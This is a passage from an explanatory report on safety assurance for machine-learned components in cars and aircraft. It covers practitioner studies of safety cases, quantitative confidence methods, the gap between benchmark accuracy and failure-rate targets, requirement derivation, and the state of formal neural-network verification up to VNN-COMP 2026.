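Borg and colleagues cite both the workshops and the survey as reasons for choosing a safety cage. The workshop participants strongly encouraged that choice. But the team submitted its funding application on 13 June 2017, more than two weeks before the survey opened, and the five types of solution that respondents rated did not include safety cages. The clearest support from the survey was one automotive architect's comment that self-driving systems would have to stay within "guard rails".

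### How practitioners judge a safety case

A developer with every tool on the SMILE list still has to persuade somebody that the resulting evidence is good enough. Nineteen practitioners were interviewed about how they decide whether to believe a safety case. They most often ask colleagues to review it, look for reasons why its claims might be false, or compare it against a checklist. They preferred these methods to numerical ones, which they thought would add work and produce subjective results that were hard to interpret. They also complained of too little guidance, and some doubted that the methods could be trusted.

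A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. For example, if the claim is that the test images represent urban roads in daylight, a reviewer might object that none of them shows low winter sun. The developer can add such images, narrow the claim, or record the objection as a remaining doubt. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) counted the parts of six published cases, including one for a ventilator. On average, each case contained 144 claims, 110 pieces of evidence and 99 defeaters.

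Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) surveyed 124 safety practitioners for *System Safety Practice*. The practitioners generally agreed that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and what people remember from earlier projects, and that current standards reach their limits in highly automated systems. Before the survey, the researchers had looked for published studies of whether the usual methods reduce how much software and control systems contribute to hazards, and found none. Practitioners may be right to distrust unvalidated numerical methods, but the methods they already use have little validation either.

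### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor must reach one decision after reading several hundred claims and pieces of evidence. Numerical methods are meant to help by combining the assessor's confidence in each piece into a confidence in the top claim. Diemert and Weber describe a method by Hobbs and Lloyd that gives each claim a degree of belief between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The user supplies the belief for each piece of evidence and decides how those values determine belief in the claims above.

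Take the earlier example of a car that must brake in time for pedestrians on urban roads in daylight, and keep two of its supporting claims: A, that the test images represent those roads, and B, that the network misses few people in them. Since the top claim needs both, the user chooses a combination called NoisyAND. The user then gives each supporting claim a weight, which is how far belief in the top claim should fall if that claim alone is false. The last number is the leakage, the chance that the top claim is false even though both supporting claims are true. If A and B are independent, a standard form of the calculation is:

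confidence = (1 − leakage) × (1 − weight of A × doubt about A) × (1 − weight of B × doubt about B)

Doubt is 1 minus belief. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure of A and gives it a weight of 0.8, is 95% sure of B and gives it a weight of 0.9, and sets the leakage at 0.05. The result is (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.10) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.05), or about 83%.

A sceptical assessor would start with the leakage. It stands for everything the argument has left out, such as brakes that respond too slowly on a wet road, and there is rarely any data on such omissions. A colleague who sets it at 0.2 gets 70% from the same evidence. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because both supporting claims depend on the same images, and one badly chosen set of roads could undermine both. The 83% is how strongly somebody believes the claim, not the share of pedestrians for whom the car brakes in time, and the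 assessor would still have to decide whether it is enough.

Long arguments make this worse. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a stricter way of writing safety cases, calculates confidence in the top claim by multiplying together the confidence in every claim that rests directly on evidence. With 110 such claims, each 99% certain, the result is only 33%. The rule may be mathematically sound, but to reach 95%, an assessor would need to be about 99.95% sure of each claim, and few people can tell 99% from 99.95% by reading a test report.

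*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Their inventors had usually supported them with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway repeated these examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the answers became implausible. Staying close to the originals made it harder for inventors to object that their technique had been misused. The researchers found counterexamples for nine of the twelve.

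For example, one of the twelve methods, by Denney, Pai and Habli, calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets that specification. If the specification is certainly wrong and the proof is certainly right, equal weights give 50% confidence. But proof that software meets the wrong specification is no evidence that it does the right thing.

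Hobbs and Lloyd's method was among the three for which Graydon and Holloway had no counterexample. That doesn't establish that it works, since its inventors, like those of nearly all the other methods, had not tested it empirically. Graydon and Holloway concluded that numerical methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They wanted controlled experiments or historical studies, which could show, for example, whether systems that scored highly went on to have fewer accidents. Researchers have since used elementary probability bounds to develop a method that avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This addresses the mathematical criticism, but it can't show whether the numbers people enter are sound.

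The complaint about extra work is easier to check. Diemert and Weber estimated how much work three methods would require for a safety case with 357 parts. Hobbs and Lloyd's method would require 971 decisions in the worst case. On average, it would require 480 and take 14 hours if software supplied default settings for four out of five steps in the argument. A method based on Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates how acceptable a claim seems from how sure the user is of that opinion, would take 26 hours. Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, in which users mostly choose from named levels of belief instead of typing in numbers, would take 13.

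The researchers calculated these times by multiplying an assumed time per item by the number of items. They allowed five minutes for each piece of evidence, which accounts for about 11 of the 14 hours. Five minutes is reasonable for checking that a manager signed a document, but far too short for judging whether a million images represent a city's roads. At half an hour per piece of evidence, the total would be nearly 70 hours. An assessor has to study the evidence with or without this method, though, so the method itself adds only a few hours. The software's defaults are a bigger concern, because they save time by filling in the weights and the leakage, which are the judgements an assessor would most want to question.

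 Anyone who simply goes along with the default settings has adopted a stranger's guess about what the argument left out.

### Explanations as evidence

Explainable AI methods show why a model made a particular decision. One common kind produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced the result. Developers can use it to check that a pedestrian detector is responding to the pedestrian. If the heatmap highlights the zebra crossing instead, the network may have learned to predict people wherever there are white stripes.

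Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts in German-speaking countries about whether explainable AI (XAI) methods could help with certification. The experts had used these methods successfully to find errors and biases, check that a model behaved plausibly and understand their data better. But they did not think an explanation could establish that a model was safe. Some expected explanations to matter very little in certification, while others saw them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proof.

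One reason for caution is that two methods can give different explanations for the same decision, and nobody knows which is true. The experts often chose a method because it was easy to use. Many relied on SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, even though they doubted its reliability and knew of published criticism of it.

Two of the interviewees pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, but generally assume that the evidence itself is correct. A manufacturer could submit a misleading heatmap in good faith. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that its explanations are right, which is hardly possible at present, or the certifier must learn enough about the explanation method to check them.

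Another interviewee pointed out that ordinary software testing also depends on assumptions, which people rarely write down. Testers assume that similar inputs produce similar behaviour, so one test can stand for many. They also assume that a competent programmer does not make completely unpredictable mistakes. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network, since it is hard to say which images count as similar and nobody programmed the network's decisions.

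The experts asked for definite certification requirements, including specific metrics, and for advice on which explanation method to use when. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises an earlier German study in which firms in the car, finance and food industries made similar requests. Many German practitioners use an assessment catalogue of about 160 pages, but it is designed mainly for final assessments and gives little help during development. The firms wanted performance thresholds, named tools, instructions they could act on and best practice for collecting data.

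### Data that nobody can trace

Data came up again in the most recent interviews. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on automotive and other safety-critical AI.

A product owner who worked with data from vehicle fleets said that the most severe crashes destroy the equipment that records the data. A team can therefore study 10,000 crashes and believe it understands them while missing the most serious 10%, which the product owner estimated include 95% of the fatal ones. If those figures are right, the recorded data understate the share of crashes that are fatal by a factor of about 18. Collecting more data with the same equipment would not help, because the most severe crashes would still be missing.

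Other participants had trouble working out why a vehicle had misbehaved. Older driving systems have separate modules for perception, planning and control, so engineers can inspect what passes between them. Some newer systems use one network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. One participant called this a "pixel to torque" problem, since the cause of a wrong movement could lie in the image, the training data or the network itself. Practitioners therefore wanted data lineage, a record that lets them trace a decision back to the model and then to the data behind it.

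Checking the data is difficult too. One engineer said a script can miss a lane marking that a labeller drew in the wrong place, and there are too many markings for people to inspect. The engineer's team trains a model on all the labelled data, then looks for sequences where the model's predictions differ greatly from the labels. This finds many mistakes, but it will tend to miss errors the labellers made consistently, because the model was trained on the same kind of labels.

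Several of these problems persist because no one is responsible for them. Each team could vouch for its own data source, model or check, but no one was responsible for the whole chain, and a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union, mostly in finance and auditing, and found that responsibilities were similarly unclear between technical and legal teams.

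### The needs, ranked

The table shows how many of six studies support each need. It leaves out Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey, which was about safety practice in general. The two entries for Fresz and colleagues are the explainability interviews and the earlier work with German companies.

| Need | Studies | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance on which method to use and how to apply it | 4 | The 19 safety case interviews; Fresz and colleagues (explainability); Fresz and colleagues (companies); Wang and Groth |
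| Pass criteria, such as metrics and thresholds | 3 | Borg and colleagues; Fresz and colleagues (explainability); Fresz and colleagues (companies) |
| Ways to specify what data to collect and check that they cover the right situations | 3 | Borg and colleagues; Fresz and colleagues (companies); Gopinath and colleagues |
| Tools that keep track of data and models throughout their lives | 3 | Borg and colleagues; Gopinath and colleagues; Wang and Groth |
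| Clear responsibility for the whole chain of evidence | 2 | Gopinath and colleagues; Wang and Groth |
| A notation for requirements | 1 | Borg and colleagues |
| Simulation and automatic test generation | 1 | Borg and colleagues |

Guidance ranks first, and complete worked examples would be an obvious way to provide it. The ranking is a weak guide to importance, though. A requirements notation ranks near the bottom, yet it is hard to set a pass mark for a pedestrian detector before someone has written down what the detector must do. The counts also depend on what the researchers asked. People interviewed about data quality will talk about data, and only the SMILE team asked broadly about verification.

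None of the studies drew a random sample. The SMILE team invited its extended network and advertised in LinkedIn groups, Fresz and colleagues approached people they knew, and Gopinath and colleagues combined deliberate selection with referrals. Interviews like these are good for discovering problems but poor for measuring how common they are. Even if the 49 SMILE respondents had been a random sample, the figure of 59% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and because they were volunteers, nobody can calculate the actual margin. The survey also shows some sign of bias, because respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to consider it more important to their organisation's future, and such people are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

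The sample is thinnest outside the car industry. None of the six studies concentrates on aircraft, trains or medical devices, and the SMILE survey's 14 aerospace and five railway respondents are too few to show whether those industries have different needs.

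## Why does a high accuracy score not amount to safety evidence?

Many practitioners want a pass mark for learned components. Machine learning researchers already report accuracy, the share of test examples a model gets right, which looks like one. The National Academies compare the 97.0% accuracy of what they call today's best computer vision algorithm with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), which they describe as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap alone. That conclusion is sound, but the comparison supports it only weakly because the two figures have different units.

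### Per image and per hour

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reported a top-5 accuracy of 97.0% for its largest image-recognition network on the ImageNet photographs. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The network's first guess was right for 84.3% of the images. A car's brakes can act on only one answer, so the relevant error rate is closer to 16% than to 3%. Newer networks had beaten this one by 2025.

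Neither correction matters much compared with a factor of 30 million. According to the National Academies, deep learning has cut the ImageNet error rate from 26% to under 3%, roughly a ninefold reduction. Reaching one error in a billion images would take about eight more reductions of that size.

The units matter more. An accuracy of 97% is a rate per image. The National Academies' summary gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹ figure, and Frueh explains it as "error-free 99.9999999 percent of the time". Their first chapter links the figure to IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and adds a nine, which makes it ten times stricter. For a function that runs continuously, such as collision avoidance, the standard's measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

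A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour, and a 3% error rate makes 3,240 of them wrong. Most of these errors may be harmless. The network might mistake one breed of dog for another, or lose a distant pedestrian for a thirtieth of a second. If every wrong frame caused a crash, the network would have to make no more than about one error in 10¹⁴ images, and the gap would be far wider than the comparison suggests.

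Accuracy also doesn't measure how the errors are spread over time. At the same 97% accuracy, the 3,240 wrong frames could occur about once a second, in which case simple software could smooth them over, or in one unbroken stretch of 108 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 kilometres.

Redundancy narrows the gap less than a simple calculation suggests, because detectors' errors are correlated. If six detectors each get 3% of images wrong and their errors are independent, all six are wrong together on 0.03⁶ of the images, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below one in a billion per image. (Getting below one such image in a billion hours would take ten detectors.) But six networks trained on similar photographs will tend to miss the same pedestrian on a foggy road. If every such network gets the same one image in 1,000 wrong, adding more of them cannot bring the combined error rate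 below one in 1,000. Radar and lidar, which the National Academies suggest as safeguards, should help more than a seventh camera network because they often fail for different reasons, but engineers still have to measure how often the sensors fail at the same time.

### How long a test would take

A manufacturer could ignore accuracy and run the complete system until it has shown that dangerous failures are rare enough. If these failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, that chance must be no more than 5%, which requires rT to be at least about 3. The test must therefore run for about 3/r hours without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

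A target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour requires 300,000 hours of driving. One car driving continuously would need 34 years, but a fleet of 500 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would need 75 days. A target of 10⁻⁹ requires three billion hours, which would take the same fleet about 2,000 years.

Even these figures assume that no failures occur during testing. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r. The test roads must also resemble the roads customers will drive on, and the software must stay the same throughout. A retrained network is a new product, so strictly the count starts again. Testing alone can therefore support a moderate target, but it cannot realistically support the strictest ones.

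Engineers avoid this problem by splitting the claim into parts they can test. Suppose someone steps into a car's path once in every 1,000 hours of driving. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour then permits one miss in a million encounters. If a camera and a radar each miss one encounter in 1,000, and their misses are independent, the pair meets the target. The rule of three applies to encounters as well as hours, so testers could establish each sensor's figure with 3,000 encounters and no misses, which is feasible on a test track.

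The weak point is again the assumption that the sensors fail independently. A child stepping out from behind a parked van may be hidden from both. If the radar misses one in ten of the people whom the camera misses, the pair misses one person in 10,000, which is a hundred times the acceptable rate. Testing directly for joint misses would take three million encounters, so in practice engineers have to argue from how the sensors work.

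### From a system target to a network requirement

Troubitsyna and colleagues report that participants in the Dagstuhl seminar objected to the idea of a safety metric for machine learning. The participants regarded safety as a property of a whole system, so they thought only performance metrics make sense for a component. They wanted a systematic way to derive those metrics from the system's safety targets, and thought metrics should be defined for particular requirements rather than for components in general.

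In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through such a derivation for a system that alerts the crew of a taxiing aircraft when it approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network searches camera images for the signs. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, takes most of the starting figures from an earlier safety assessment of the same system.

The derivation starts with the severity of a missing alert, which counts as a minor failure because pilots look out for these signs anyway. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers then divide this allowance using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the component failures behind it. Signs missed by the learned component get a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight, so the budget for each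 sign is half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 5,000.

The network has several chances to see each sign. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 metres to stop. The camera has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds. In that time the system examines 12 images, and it confirms a sign if the network finds one in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign only when the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses a sign in any one image with probability p, and the 12 results are independent, then:

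probability of missing the sign = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result stays within the budget if p is at most about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, and at that level the formula gives one missed sign in about 20,000.

A network that fails on one image in ten would do badly on a benchmark, but it can be good enough here because a miss has mild consequences, the system only backs up the pilots' own lookout, and the network gets 12 attempts.

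Pai also calculates how many test images would show that the network meets the requirement. A tester needs at least 26,393 independent images to have no more than a one in 1,000 chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than 1.2 percentage points. Several frames from one video of one sign do not count as independent, so the tester would have to film far more than 26,393 frames.

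### Twelve looks at the same sign

The formula has the same weakness as the six detectors. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, and images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same. If the network cannot read a faded sign in the first image, it may well miss it in all 12. In the extreme case, where the network finds each sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image means missing 10% of signs, 500 times the budget. The system would also fail the requirement if just one sign in 1,000 were consistently invisible to the network. It would then miss five times as many signs as the budget allows, while the miss rate per image would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

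Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but defends assuming independence when setting requirements, though not when verifying them. For verification, testers would have to use realistic sequences of images. This defence works if they check the budget for missed signs, which is Pai's first requirement. By the rule of three, that takes about 15,000 encounters with signs and no misses. If they check only that the network succeeds on 90% of images, they will learn little about how many signs it will fail to report to the crew.

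A stricter target shows how heavily the formula depends on its assumptions. If the budget were a million times smaller, at one missed sign in five billion, the formula would require the miss rate per image to fall only from 12.4% to 1.6%. This calculation alone does not justify accepting a network that fails on one image in 60 as safe enough for a catastrophic hazard.

Changes in the operating conditions cause a similar problem, which machine learning researchers call distribution shift. Suppose heavy rain triples the network's miss rate, from 10% to 30% of images. Even if the images were independent, the system would miss about one sign in 26. If it rains that hard 1% of the time, the misses in the rain alone would be almost twice the whole budget. The average miss rate per image would rise from 10% to 10.2%, a change that few people would notice in a table of results. Pai notes that the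 calculation holds only while the mix of inputs stays stable, so developers have to describe the operational design domain carefully and decide how long that description will remain true.

Pai's method does not yet cover false alarms, and Pai says this makes the requirements too optimistic. Crews may start to ignore a system that keeps warning them about signs that are not there.

### Labels, borders and runtime monitors

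*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) addresses some of what Pai leaves out. Its example is a network that recognises stop signs on German public roads. The target is 99.99% confidence that the network misses a sign without giving a warning at most 0.2% of the time. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, 0.2% would be 200 misses, but a network with a higher true miss rate could stay under 200 by chance, so the network passes only with fewer than 149.

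That assumes that every label in the test set is right and that nobody uses the system outside its intended scope. Neither is realistic, so the table adds such factors one at a time and shows how each changes the miss rate that testing must establish.

| Added to the calculation | Miss rate that testing must establish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | at most 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope, for example in France or after a redesign of the signs | at most 0.15% |
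| A runtime monitor catches at least 30% of the misses | at most 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects about half of the out-of-scope use | at most 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | at most 0.15% |

The researchers assume that the network fails on every out-of-scope input, because nobody can test it on a representative sample of such inputs. They also assume that each wrong label hides a real miss. On its own, an error in one label per 1,000 cuts the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64. On the same assumption, a test set with that error rate could never support a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000, however large it was. Benchmarks rarely need labels that accurate, because every network is tested against the same mistakes.

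The monitor in the table might work by estimating how uncertain each of the network's answers is. In the example, it catches 85 of about 200 misses (42%) in testing, but the researchers credit it with only 30% because the sample is small.

Kläs and colleagues give no numerical credit to more ambitious monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, though they still recommend them as a last line of defence. Testers can measure how often such a monitor raises a false alarm on familiar images, but they have no representative collection of unfamiliar ones on which to measure how many it catches. This makes the SMILE team's safety cage harder to justify, because it depends on recognising images unlike the training data. A simple check of the car's position is easier to justify because developers can estimate how often cars cross the border and how reliably the positioning works.

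The stop-sign calculation treats each image separately, so it leaves out persistence, the main factor in Pai's example. A real safety case would need to account for both per-image errors and their persistence, and to estimate how often drivers encounter the hazard.

### What each community measures

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes the chain of events that such calculations are meant to capture. The chain begins with a cause, such as a training set with very few wheelchair users. As a result, the network does not recognise wheelchair users reliably, which Burton calls an insufficiency. A particular scene, perhaps a wheelchair user crossing at dusk, then triggers an error in the network's output. The error becomes a system failure only if nothing downstream compensates for it.

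Developers can gather evidence at several points along this chain. They can measure the failure rate of the machine learning system, including any software that filters the network's output. They can test the network for particular weaknesses, such as clustered errors or sensitivity to small changes in lighting. They can also measure what share of errors the monitors and other sensors catch in operation. If this evidence is not convincing, they can improve the training data, choose a different kind of model or narrow the conditions in which the system operates. Burton expects that a single kind of evidence will usually not be enough. For example, a measured failure rate is only an approximation, because nobody knows exactly how often each situation arises on public roads.

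Benchmark accuracy describes the network in isolation and generally gives every error the same weight. Burton points out that software processing the network's output can filter out scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones, and false alarms more easily than misses. Suppose two pedestrian detectors are tested on 1,000 images with a pedestrian and 1,000 without. The first misses 10 people and raises 50 false alarms, so its accuracy is 97%. The second misses 30 people and raises 10 false alarms, so its accuracy is 98%. A benchmark would rank the second one higher, but a safety engineer with a good filter for false alarms would probably choose the first.

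Burton thinks progress has been slow because each community has done only part of the work. Safety researchers have described processes and structures for safety cases without defining in detail what evidence would be good enough. Machine learning researchers have improved one property of their models at a time and produced many unconnected metrics, without establishing whether better scores lead to acceptable safety. Burton thinks researchers who propose a safety method should show that it reduces the overall rate of dangerous failures as well as improving the property it targets.

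This diagnosis is fair, and it also applies to Burton's paper. Its worked example requires a car to detect each pedestrian correctly within any sequence of N images, with a detection rate "sufficient to avoid collisions", but gives no value for N or the rate. Pai gives the equivalent numbers for detecting an airport sign, where a miss does far less harm.

### Looking behind the average

Statistical checks from industry reveal some of the detail that a single score hides. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-step procedure developed by Airbus and the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. Its main example is a network that predicts how close parts of an aircraft's fuselage are to structural failure under different loads. The network rates each type of failure from 0 (extreme risk) to 5 (very low risk). Engineers would use it in place of slower simulations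 during design, not to control an aircraft in flight.

On about a million test cases, the model's predictions had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Many papers would report only this score, but the team also plotted the errors. Most were within about 0.01 on the five-point scale, but a few were much larger than a normal distribution would predict, and some of these made a structure look considerably safer than it was. Such errors are so rare that they barely affect an average.

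The team also found that the errors were much more scattered at a few of the stringers, the stiffeners that run along the fuselage, than at the rest. Engineers can respond by collecting more data for those places or checking whether the physics there is unusually difficult.

In an earlier step, the team checks whether the test is fair. If the test cases are nearly identical to the training cases, a network can score well by memorising, and if they are too different, it has had no chance to learn what they require. The team compares each test case's distance from its nearest training case with the usual distances between training cases, and accepts the test set only if at least 95% of its cases fall within the usual range. Benchmark users seldom have to do this because their data comes already split into training and test sets.

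The procedure also attaches a margin of error to each prediction. In the example, the margin runs from 0.045 below the predicted value to 0.048 above it, and should contain the true value at least 90% of the time. Out of a million cases, up to 100,000 could still fall outside it, including the extreme errors that matter most. To decide whether the network is good enough, a stress engineer would need a limit on how often it may overrate a structure's strength, and by how much. That limit has to come from the aircraft's safety analysis, because test data cannot supply it.

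## How far has formal verification of neural networks reached industry?

Formal verification tries to prove that a trained neural network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set, including inputs that engineers haven't tested. A verification tool takes the network, the set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that gives an unacceptable output), or no answer if it runs out of time. University researchers have developed such tools for about a decade, and an aircraft system was one of the first they analyzed.

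### Bounding a very small network

Most of the networks in this research contain rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Suppose a network with two of them helps to steer a taxiing aircraft back to the centreline. The input x is the aircraft's distance from the line in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and the output is the size of the steering correction:

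correction = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

An engineer wants to prove that the correction never exceeds 1.5. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many distances between −1 and 1. Interval bounds cover the whole range at once. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit gives a number between 0 and 1, and the correction lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the 1.5 limit. It allows both units to reach 1 together, which is impossible because the aircraft cannot be on both sides of the line at once.

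Splitting the problem into cases removes the impossible combination. If x is positive or zero, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. If x is negative, the first gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. The correction is therefore never more than 1, which completes the engineer's proof.

Tools can also tighten the bounds without splitting, by replacing each unit with a straight line that never falls below it. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1. The best current tools first tighten the bounds as far as they can with such lines, and split only if the bounds are still too loose.

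Splitting gives two cases per unit, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, and every known method may need exponential time in the worst case. In practice, the size of network a tool can handle depends on how many units it has to split.

### How a collision-avoidance table became the standard example

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The aviation authorities have supported a successor, ACAS X. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also advise a turn. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that ACAS X takes its advice from a table calculated in advance. For each combination of factors such as distance, direction and speed, the table rates every available manoeuvre, and the system chooses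 the one with the best rating.

The table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as it did in simulation. A set of 45 small networks needed less than 3 megabytes.

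These networks suited verification researchers well. Each has only five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs. The inputs are quantities such as distance and heading, so an engineer can express "the intruder is close and straight ahead" as ranges of numbers. Nobody can define a pedestrian in a photograph that way. The table also provides a reference for the right answer, since the network is supposed to agree with it.

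*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool that could verify larger ReLU networks than earlier dedicated tools, which had handled 10 to 20 hidden units. It starts from a standard method for solving linear inequalities and lets the ReLU rules be broken temporarily during the search. It splits a unit into cases only after several attempts to repair it have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to resolve the rest.

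The team checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. It proved for 42 networks that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Another property sets a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove it for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Reluplex also timed out on one property that concerns a single network.

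For one network, Reluplex found an input where the advice differed from the table's. This confirmed a fault already seen in simulation, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. That may well be right, but it means the fault was in the requirement rather than the networks. An assessor would want to know who made that decision and whether they would have made it before seeing the result.

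Verification tools have improved rapidly since then. The annual competition for these tools uses the same ten properties in 186 queries, each combining one property with one network. In 2026, three tools answered all 186, including those that Reluplex failed to answer in 2017. The limit was 116 seconds per query, but most queries took a few seconds. The tools proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

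### From proof to approval

There is no sign that anyone has certified an ACAS Xu network. The ACAS X logic that regulators have accepted is a table. Katz, Moss and colleagues, including Mykel Kochenderfer, who also worked on Reluplex, review the systems that have gone through regulatory acceptance. They mention the networks only as research that helped to start the field of neural network verification, and they expect certifying neural networks to require new regulatory processes.

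The ten properties would not have been enough in any case, because they cover only some situations in which the right advice is obvious. They do not show whether the network agrees with the table in other situations, or whether an aircraft that follows the advice for a minute avoids a collision. Researchers have since proved collision avoidance for simplified, open-source versions of the system by analyzing the network and the aircraft's motion together over time.

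Manufacturers can also keep using the table that the networks would replace. Industry standards for ACAS X supply the logic, so a manufacturer only has to implement the lookups. Using a network would save memory, but the manufacturer would have to justify every difference from the table. If avionics computers get enough memory for the table, manufacturers will lose much of their reason to take on that work.

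Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose to keep part of the table. They run the network on every point of the table's grid and store the correct answer for each point the network gets wrong. In flight, the system looks in this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds nothing. In the best designs, the network gets at least 97% of the points right. For the simplified horizontal system, the network and the list together are almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

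This solution is attractive because a bad network only increases the memory needed. However, it tests every grid point without proving anything about the inputs between them, and an aircraft is rarely exactly 5,000 feet from an intruder at exactly 30 degrees. The guarantee therefore holds only if the system rounds its measurements to the grid, or if someone shows separately that the answers between grid points are safe. An earlier version addressed this for only one pair of aircraft speeds. Verification tools, including Reluplex, checked 304,000 small boxes of neighbouring inputs, and the system used the table wherever the tools could not confirm that the network agreed with it. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than those in the 2026 study.

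### What the 2026 competition shows about scale

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Its organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results. Thirteen tools took part, and the 30 benchmarks contained 3,618 queries in total.

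The winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at American universities. The table shows its results on seven benchmarks.

| Task of the network | Proposed by | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Properties from Katz, Barrett and colleagues | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Collins Aerospace | 45 | 17 | 0 |
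| Power flow in an electricity grid | Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising photographs (VGG-16) | Stony Brook University | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Detecting objects, simplified | The α,β-CROWN team | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognising traffic signs | West University of Timisoara | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small pictures, hard cases | RWTH Aachen University | 27 | 11 | 22 |

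VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. A few thousand neurons is no longer a general limit for formal verification, although *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that verification is intractable for larger networks.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because the difficulty depends heavily on the property being checked. Each VGG-16 query checks whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph could alter the network's answer. Some queries allow only a single pixel to change. A proof for 18 photographs does not extend to any others.

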